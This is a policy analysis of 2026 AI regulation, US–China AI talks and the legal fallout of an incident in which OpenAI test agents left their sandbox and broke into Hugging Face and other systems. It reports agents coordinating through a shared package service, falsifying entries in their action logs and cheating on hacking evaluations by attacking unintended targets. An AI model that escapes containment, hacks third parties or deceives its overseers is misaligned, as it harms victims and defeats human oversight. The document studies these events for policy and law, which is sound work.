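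Under voluntary disclosure, outsiders also cannot tell how many incidents occur, because they see only those that a company noticed, recognised as important and decided to publish. A company with poor monitoring can look safer than one that investigates thoroughly, and OpenAI and Anthropic may look worse than some competitors partly because they searched harder.

On this evidence, the two companies deserve some credit for honesty but much less for speed. A firm deadline for notifying victims and an authority would address the delay without requiring companies to get permission to release a model. The task force's October instruction to report incidents was a step towards such a deadline, but companies could still decide what to report and when.

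Many voters had worries that the accord's four steps don't address. Boak reports that AI had become a political liability before the midterm elections, with many voters opposing new data centres and fearing for jobs and children's education. Trump said the executives had also agreed to win over communities near data centres by giving more money to local schools or reducing energy costs.

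## China: the argument for restraint and the talks of autumn 2026

Competition with China was Trump's main reason for caution when he said in July that he was looking at controls. Less than four months later, he announced that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to work together on AI guardrails.

### Trump's argument

The remarks that Mitchell quotes contain an argument in four steps:

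1. The United States leads China in AI "by a lot".
2. China has "virtually no controls".
3. Controls slow down the country that adopts them.
4. Whoever wins in AI wins overall.

If all four steps are true, American controls would risk something enormously valuable and get nothing from China in return. Trump never stated the third step outright, but he relied on it when he said he did not want restrictions that would suddenly leave America second. The first step is hard to reconcile with the rest, because a country with a large lead could lose some time and still be ahead.

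### How big the lead is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch combines many test results into one scale, then measures how long it takes a Chinese model to match an American score. In December 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind the best American models.

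Whether seven months is "a lot" depends on how fast the field is moving. If AI hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, as Britain's AI Security Institute estimated, a model seven months ahead would be nearly three times as capable at hacking, which is a big advantage while it lasts. But a seven-month lead also means that a Chinese developer could have a model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview within a year of Anthropic's announcement.

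The comparison covers only models that outsiders can test. American companies keep stronger ones in-house, as the July incident showed, and Chinese companies may do the same. Anthropic and the White House also say that Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones. If so, some of China's progress may depend on America's.

The gap in chips is probably wider. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He had an interest in saying so, since he was defending the administration's chip restrictions. But if he is right, much of the American lead comes from hardware, and a rule about testing models would not affect that part of it.

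### What China controls

Trump was wrong about China if he meant AI regulation in general. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it offers the Chinese public an AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Trump said in December 2025 that China did not make its companies seek approvals, which is close to the opposite of the truth for public chatbots.

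A 2024 technical standard shows what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025.

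Since September 2025, Chinese services have also had to label AI-generated content. Text, images, audio and video need a noticeable label, and files need a hidden one in their metadata. These rules help censors and fraud investigators, and some also protect users. However, they mainly control a model's output to the public, so a model could pass the question bank and still be very good at breaking into computers.

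China has far fewer binding rules on dangerous AI abilities. The Cyberspace Administration backed a revised AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025 that discusses loss of human control and help with weapons, but it is only guidance. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for better monitoring of AI risks but don't require developers to test a model's hacking ability before release. The 2023 measures exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so they would not cover a Chinese developer running an internal test like OpenAI's.

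Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. The duty falls on the operator of the affected network, whether or not AI was involved.

Beijing can also act without a detailed rule. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start. An AI company that got a call from the Chinese government would probably comply without waiting for it to cite a law. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic was similarly abrupt, but an American company can take the government to court with some hope of winning.

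So "virtually no controls" is badly wrong about content but closer to the truth about frontier risks. California's 2025 law requires developers to have a protocol against catastrophes, which the Chinese rules described here do not. Thorbecke (2026) argues in a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that it is becoming harder for Chinese companies to treat safety as a side issue.

### What controls cost

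The American evidence on delay comes from only a few cases. The 13-day wait for GPT-5.6, the loss of Fable 5 for less than three weeks and the August framework's 30-day limit are all short compared with a seven-month lead.

China's experience suggests that approval can take much longer. Baidu, the Chinese search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, after receiving approval. Officials were still writing the rules for much of that time, and Baidu may have needed some of the time to improve the product. Still, a wait of more than five months would use up most of the American lead if Washington imposed it on every new model and Chinese companies faced no similar delay.

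A control's effect on the lead also depends on what it delays. A 30-day review pushes each release back by 30 days, but the delays do not add up if the developer keeps working on the next model during the review. The lead in released models would fall once, from seven months to six. A control that slowed research would reduce the lead further every month.

If both countries were advancing at the same speed and American progress then slowed by 10%, the lead would shrink by a tenth of a month each month, and China would catch up after 70 months. It would catch up after 14 months if the pace of American progress halved, and after seven if progress stopped completely. The real figures could be better or worse. Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down too, but a rule that drove researchers abroad could set the United States back more than the delay itself.

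"Controls" differ too much to discuss as one thing. A duty to report an incident takes some staff time, but a pause in training could eliminate the entire US lead over China within a year, so Trump's worry is well founded in the case of a pause.

Accidents also cause delays, and a count of the weeks lost to regulation should include the weeks lost to accidents. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run for at least as long as the review period in Trump's order. OpenAI chose to pause, though, and no one can say that a particular rule would have prevented the incident.

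### Whether the winner takes everything

The last step in Trump's argument is the hardest to test, because there is no agreed finishing line in AI. A country can be months behind in building models and still gain a great deal by using them well in factories, hospitals and its army. The Brookings Institution's discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* starts by observing that the two countries have different AI strategies, which makes it less obvious that one will simply beat the other.

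Trump could be right in one scenario. If AI systems soon do most of the work of building better AI systems, a small lead could grow quickly, because the leader's researchers would have better automated help than their rivals, and the follower might eventually be unable to catch up. The July petition rested on the same possibility, so the idea is not fanciful.

The case for restraint in regulating AI is strongest when it concerns China. Chinese developers can ignore American rules and publish their models' weights for anyone to use. Bessent told CNBC in November that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A defender with the better model can find and fix flaws first. On this view, slowing down would make Americans less safe even if every American company behaved perfectly.

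But the same scenario makes accidents more dangerous. If automated research lets a company improve its models faster than its staff can understand them, being first does little to keep it from losing control of them. OpenAI, for example, was at the frontier in July when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that American executives often blame China for the race when the fiercest pressure seems to come from one another. A rule that applied to all the large American developers would ease some of that pressure without Beijing's consent, but it could not remove the pressure that comes from China.

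The two rivals also have a reason to agree on limits. Neither government wants a system that nobody controls attacking its banks or military networks, and neither gains much from being the first to build one. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that Washington need not trust China, share its best models or slow down to have a national security interest in making the race safer. That answers Trump's objection to modest measures such as sharing warnings. It does not help much with an agreement to limit training, because software is easier to hide than a missile silo and each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

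Each side also suspects the other's motives. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes Beijing's diplomacy on AI rules as a threat to America. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, warned that safety talks could become another American attempt to contain China. She wants the talks kept apart from the trade dispute and limited to showing each side what the other fears and what it is doing about it.

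### The September dialogue and incident channel

Official talks on AI safety were resuming after a two-year break. The last notable agreement came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and announced new channels for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the promise of these channels as uncertain.

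Expectations were mixed before Xi's visit to Washington in September. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. Its full headline also includes advice not to count the two leaders out. At preparatory meetings the weekend before the visit, Bessent discussed a channel for AI incidents.

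The White House published the results late on Friday 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports two: the governments would hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

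China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the wording is almost identical, which suggests that officials had negotiated it. The White House said the next exchange would be "by November 2026", while the Chinese version had "in November 2026". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version uses "AI", even in the name of the dialogue.

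Nobody explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other, which is a more serious problem than that difference. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

A channel could be useful if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company. Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But Washington could explain only an intrusion it knew about, and OpenAI itself did not know about the July intrusion while it was happening. The channel would work much better if companies had to report intrusions promptly to their own government, but in September no federal law required OpenAI to do so.

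### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. It was their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

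The first reports emphasised disagreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control. By the next day, however, Trump was saying that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, according to *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. He called them "joint guardrails" and gave no details.

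These positions are compatible if Trump objected to worldwide rules but was happy to make a deal with Xi. Still, his language had changed notably from his September post rejecting new guardrails.

The Chinese account was more restrained. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the state news agency Xinhua reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also reports that Trump called for cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Xinhua does not mention joint guardrails or any agreement on military AI.

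The account of the military agreement comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC on 20 November as one of the trip's major achievements. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

The first of these commitments would cover a drone choosing a target or a defence system shooting down a missile, but the other two might cover neither. "Involved" is also vague. It could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that someone switched the system on. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

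Both governments put September's modest promises in writing, whereas the evidence for November's more ambitious one is a television interview:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | An "AI" dialogue and an incident channel | Separate government statements in nearly the same words |
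| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | More coordination on AI security risks, and AI under human control | Xinhua's report, which does not mention a military agreement |

An informal understanding between two leaders can still have some value, particularly if their armed forces already intend to follow it. But without a text that Beijing had accepted, Washington would have little to cite in a dispute. China's published wording on human control is broad enough to include Bessent's version without committing China to it.

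Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military agreement, and in the same interview he argued for keeping the American lead and praised the new chip restrictions. The administration evidently thought it could talk to China about AI risks without giving up the race. Nothing it announced in Washington or Shenzhen required an American developer to test a model, report an incident or slow down. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

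## Which controls would have applied to the July incident

An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release broke into another company's systems during a safety test, and OpenAI noticed days later. Most of the controls that officials, legislators and companies debated in 2026 would not have applied to such a case, or would have applied late. The table below treats the two House bills as if Congress had passed them, and the September accord as if the companies had already signed it.

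| Control | Covers the research model? | Compulsory? | Trigger | Who acts | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pre-release review | Only if OpenAI submits it | No | A planned release | The NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Export-control letter | Yes, but only foreigners' access to it | Yes | Commerce sees a national security risk | Commerce | Within hours, once Commerce knows |
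| Kill Switch Act: shutdown order | Doubtful | Yes | A covered incident outside structured testing | Homeland Security | No fixed time |
| Kill Switch Act: reporting | Doubtful | Yes | The same | The developer | 15 days after learning of the incident |
| FRONTIER Act: licensed audit | Yes | Yes, for very large developers | The developer's size | A licensed auditor, then Commerce | Reports at least every six months; 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophe |
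| September accord | Yes | No | None; the monitoring is continuous | The company's own team, an outside auditor and the board | No deadline for acting on an incident |

Only one of these controls, the export letter, was fully available in July. Trump had signed the order behind the voluntary review, but officials did not finish the testing framework until August.

### Pre-release review and export letters

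OpenAI could have submitted its research model for review, but it had little reason to, because it was not planning a launch.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a better test of what a review can do, because some of the agents ran on it and the government had examined it. The administration had reportedly cleared its public release by 7 July. Within two days, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet. Measuring Sol's capabilities gave government testers no information about the package service in OpenAI's sandbox, or about whether anyone was watching the agents there. A review can correctly find that a model is good at hacking without preventing its developer from running it in an insecure sandbox.

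Commerce can send an export letter much faster than it can review a model. In June, Anthropic switched off two models within hours of receiving such a letter. But Commerce would first have had to know about the intrusion, and OpenAI did not know until 20 July. A letter would also have been poorly suited to the incident, because export controls restrict who can access a technology, not what it does. OpenAI's foreign employees might have lost access to the research model, including any who were investigating the incident, while their American colleagues could have kept testing it.

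### The House bills and the accord

The Kill Switch Act might not cover the research model. The bill applies to a company that offers a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The research model had no customers. Even Sol, which first reached customers in June 2026, could not have earned anything in 2025. OpenAI would fall under the bill only if "system" meant a whole product line such as ChatGPT, or if Homeland Security changed the definition.

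The exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing" may also keep the incident outside the bill. On one reading, the ExploitGym run was a structured test from beginning to end, so nothing an agent did during it would count. On another, the test stopped being structured when the agents left the sandbox, because nobody had planned an attack on Hugging Face. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, since its sponsors cite this incident as a reason for passing it. But a company facing penalties of millions of dollars a day would argue for the first, and the text gives it a plausible case.

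Even if the bill did apply, a shutdown order would have come late. Homeland Security could not have acted on the intrusion before 20 July, a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out. OpenAI stopped using the research model on 25 July anyway, so an order would have ended its use at most five days sooner.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to covering what went wrong, because its licensed auditors would assess very large developers' safeguards and the models they use only in-house. An auditor visiting in the spring might have noticed that supposedly isolated agents shared a package service, or that OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on cybersecurity tests. But test set-ups can change from week to week, so an auditor who reports twice a year could easily miss one. The bill's emergency orders are less relevant, because they require an imminent catastrophic risk, and few people would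 have seen such a risk in a message board that agents used in June.

Under the September accord, an internal team with real authority might have stopped the run on 27 June, when the staff on call let it continue. But OpenAI's employees would still have made the decision, and the accord's four steps do not require a company to tell the victim or the government anything.

### The federal computer-crime law

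None of these proposals changes the existing criminal law. Supporters of the House bills argue in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* that a human who did what the agents did would be guilty of a felony. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out such an intrusion, Americans would call it cyber-espionage and expect an indictment or sanctions eventually.

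The relevant statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, list the offences that might apply:

- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it;
- accessing a computer with intent to defraud;
- knowingly transmitting code that intentionally causes damage;
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage as a result.

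All of these offences depend on someone's state of mind, and no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. Cohen and her colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, consider the last offence the most promising. A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to run a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a possible route to the internet. But recklessness in this clause applies to the damage. The access must still be intentional, and OpenAI had tried, however badly, to prevent it.

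The precedents have the same limitation. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without his further direction. In a 2021 civil case against Porsche, a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that had unintended effects on a car. These cases suggest that a defendant need not direct each step or intend the harm. But Morris released his program to spread to other people's computers and Porsche chose to send its update, while OpenAI did not choose to send its agents to Hugging Face.

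Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three situations. A user who tells an agent to hack someone is guilty, just as if they had used any other tool. A user who gives vague instructions may be guilty if the intrusion was foreseeable enough. Prosecution is hardest when an agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated, such as a security agent leaving its authorised area and entering another company's systems.

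That example closely matches the July incident, but the firm assumes that nothing similar had happened before. OpenAI had seen agents misusing the package service since May, and had turned safeguards off. Prosecutors could also rely on wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats people as knowing something if they deliberately avoided confirming it. However, what OpenAI has published looks more like a careless failure to pass information on than deliberate avoidance. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* adds that a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. Showing that one employee knew about the message board and another knew that the safeguards were off would therefore not be enough.

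Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases involving AI agents, but it cannot remove the intent requirement. On the public evidence, a conviction looks unlikely. Internal emails could change that if they showed managers expected a break-in and went ahead.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI, according to a letter from 15 state attorneys general. The FBI declined to comment in July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). There was no sign of a federal charge by early December.

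### What OpenAI might owe Hugging Face

The same federal statute lets victims sue for damage or loss, and Alston & Bird notes that they may recover the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. To recover those costs, it would have to prove a violation, including intent, but to a lower standard than in a criminal trial. The statute also rules out civil claims under it for negligently designed software, and OpenAI would probably cite that exclusion.

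A negligence claim under state law would not require proof of intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused its losses. The unmonitored tests, the alert on 27 June and the restart on 7 July would all help its case. A California law, AB 316, prevents a company from escaping liability just by arguing that its AI acted on its own, but a victim must still prove the rest of their case.

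The voluntary measures could matter here. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, observes that voluntary frameworks tend to become the standard of care that others expect, so a judge might one day compare a developer's conduct with the September accord, even though no agency can enforce it.

Some people want to go further and make developers liable even when they were careful. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes this as one of the core disputes about agents. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for treating advanced AI as an activity that is dangerous even when done carefully, roughly as courts treat blasting with explosives. Victims would then not need to prove what happened inside a developer's laboratory, which is a big advantage when the developer holds all the records. But developers would also have to pay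 for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, which might discourage useful tests as well as reckless ones.

Hugging Face has not brought any claim. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. He had publicly credited OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI had given his company access to its programme for cyber defenders.

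### Investigations and lawsuits

In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), the 15 attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote on 3 August that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and privacy statutes. They told the company to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop its internal hacking evaluations until it showed that it could run them safely.

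Alabama followed with a subpoena, announced on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called OpenAI's leadership decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's anti-hacking and unfair-competition laws. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation, and does not ask for damages. LASST argues that it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. That injury is less direct than Hugging Face's, so OpenAI may contest LASST's right to sue early in the case. OpenAI calls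 the case "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader suit on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable danger or interference that affects the community. The nuisance claim suits the July incident well because it does not depend on OpenAI having released the model or intended the break-in. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other targets named in the complaint, including the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

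California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). If those numbers are correct, the public had learned of about a third of the cases. Some of the others may have been trivial, since an agent can be out of control without breaking into anything.

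Bonta is asking for an injunction, the return of money and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted every user OpenAI misled. An injunction would probably matter more, because it could set conditions for future tests.

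OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It has a point about the wider problem, since Anthropic and Meta had also reported break-ins, but those reports are a better reason to investigate the other laboratories than to excuse OpenAI.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

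All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same words, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. Three of the four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nothing like that happened at Hugging Face. The fourth has no such requirement, but a model must meet three conditions:

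- It uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- It does so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the agents might have met the first condition, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. An August report by METR and Redwood Research strengthened the case by finding that some agents had made small false entries in the records of what they did.

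KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the second condition as an exclusion for the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower. ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking ability, not deception of OpenAI, so the condition is arguably met. The third condition is the hardest to meet because the agents did limited damage, far short of mass deaths. One could argue, though, that hundreds of agents attacking together showed a new kind of risk.

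California officials decided that SB 53 did not apply. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before the two August reports on the agents came out. There is no public sign that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, though the state keeps such reports confidential. OpenAI disclosed the hack publicly on 21 July, and a spokesperson said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

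The deadlines would have made a difference only if the laws had covered the early signs as well as the intrusion itself. This table counts from two dates when OpenAI's staff learned something important:

| Reporting deadline | From the alert on 27 June | From the discovery on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act) | 30 June | 23 July |
| Seven days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | 4 July | 27 July |
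| 15 days (SB 53, Kill Switch Act) | 12 July | 4 August |

The agents began breaking into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. A report due within 72 hours or seven days of the first alert would have reached an authority before then, and one due within 15 days could have arrived a day too late. But the staff on call in June did not think the messages were serious enough to stop the run, so they probably would not have reported them either. After the discovery, OpenAI announced the incident sooner than any of these laws would have required.

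Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim and had an interest in being right, but audits do look more useful after July than they did in 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and has since called for a stronger SB 53.

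### Testing models or supervising their use

Most of these controls focus on what a model can do before its public release, but the July incident came from how a company used a model that was never going to be released. Arnold and Llerena expect such cases to become more common because developers are usually the first to use their best models and may run them with fewer safeguards.

SB 53 addresses internal use only lightly. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Such a summary would be unlikely to mention a faulty package service. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if the law makes a company report whatever it assesses but sets no minimum for the assessment, the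 company has a reason to skip assessments or do them badly.

A serious argument against regulating internal research is that developers can learn how dangerous a model is only by letting it try dangerous things. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations, at rates of 8% to 14%, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. In about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, the model attacked something other than its intended target. Nobody would know this without such tests. If officials had to approve each experiment, researchers would run fewer of them, and companies might release models without knowing what they could do. The halt to hacking evaluations that the attorneys general requested would carry the same risk if it lasted long. OpenAI has said that even its own tighter security will slow its research.

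However, this is mainly an argument against restricting what researchers test. A developer can run the same hacking test in a better sandbox with someone watching, and can keep running tests after telling a victim about a break-in. Notification matters because victims don't always find out for themselves. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models first broke into had not noticed. Existing data breach rules mostly require the hacked company to disclose the breach, which is little help if that company doesn't know about it.

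A company can also pause internal work without giving up on research. When OpenAI's Astra reached a critical level of hacking ability in August, the company paused some internal work on it until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). That pause was voluntary, but a compulsory one could come at a worse time or last longer than necessary.

Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing the burden of reporting by letting companies send a short notice during an incident and a full report later, and by letting them combine or anonymise reports of minor events. Congress could also narrow the Kill Switch Act's exclusion so that it covers whatever happens inside a developer's own test systems but ends when a model enters someone else's systems. Researchers could then provoke a model into misbehaving as often as they liked, and would have to report it only when an outsider was affected.
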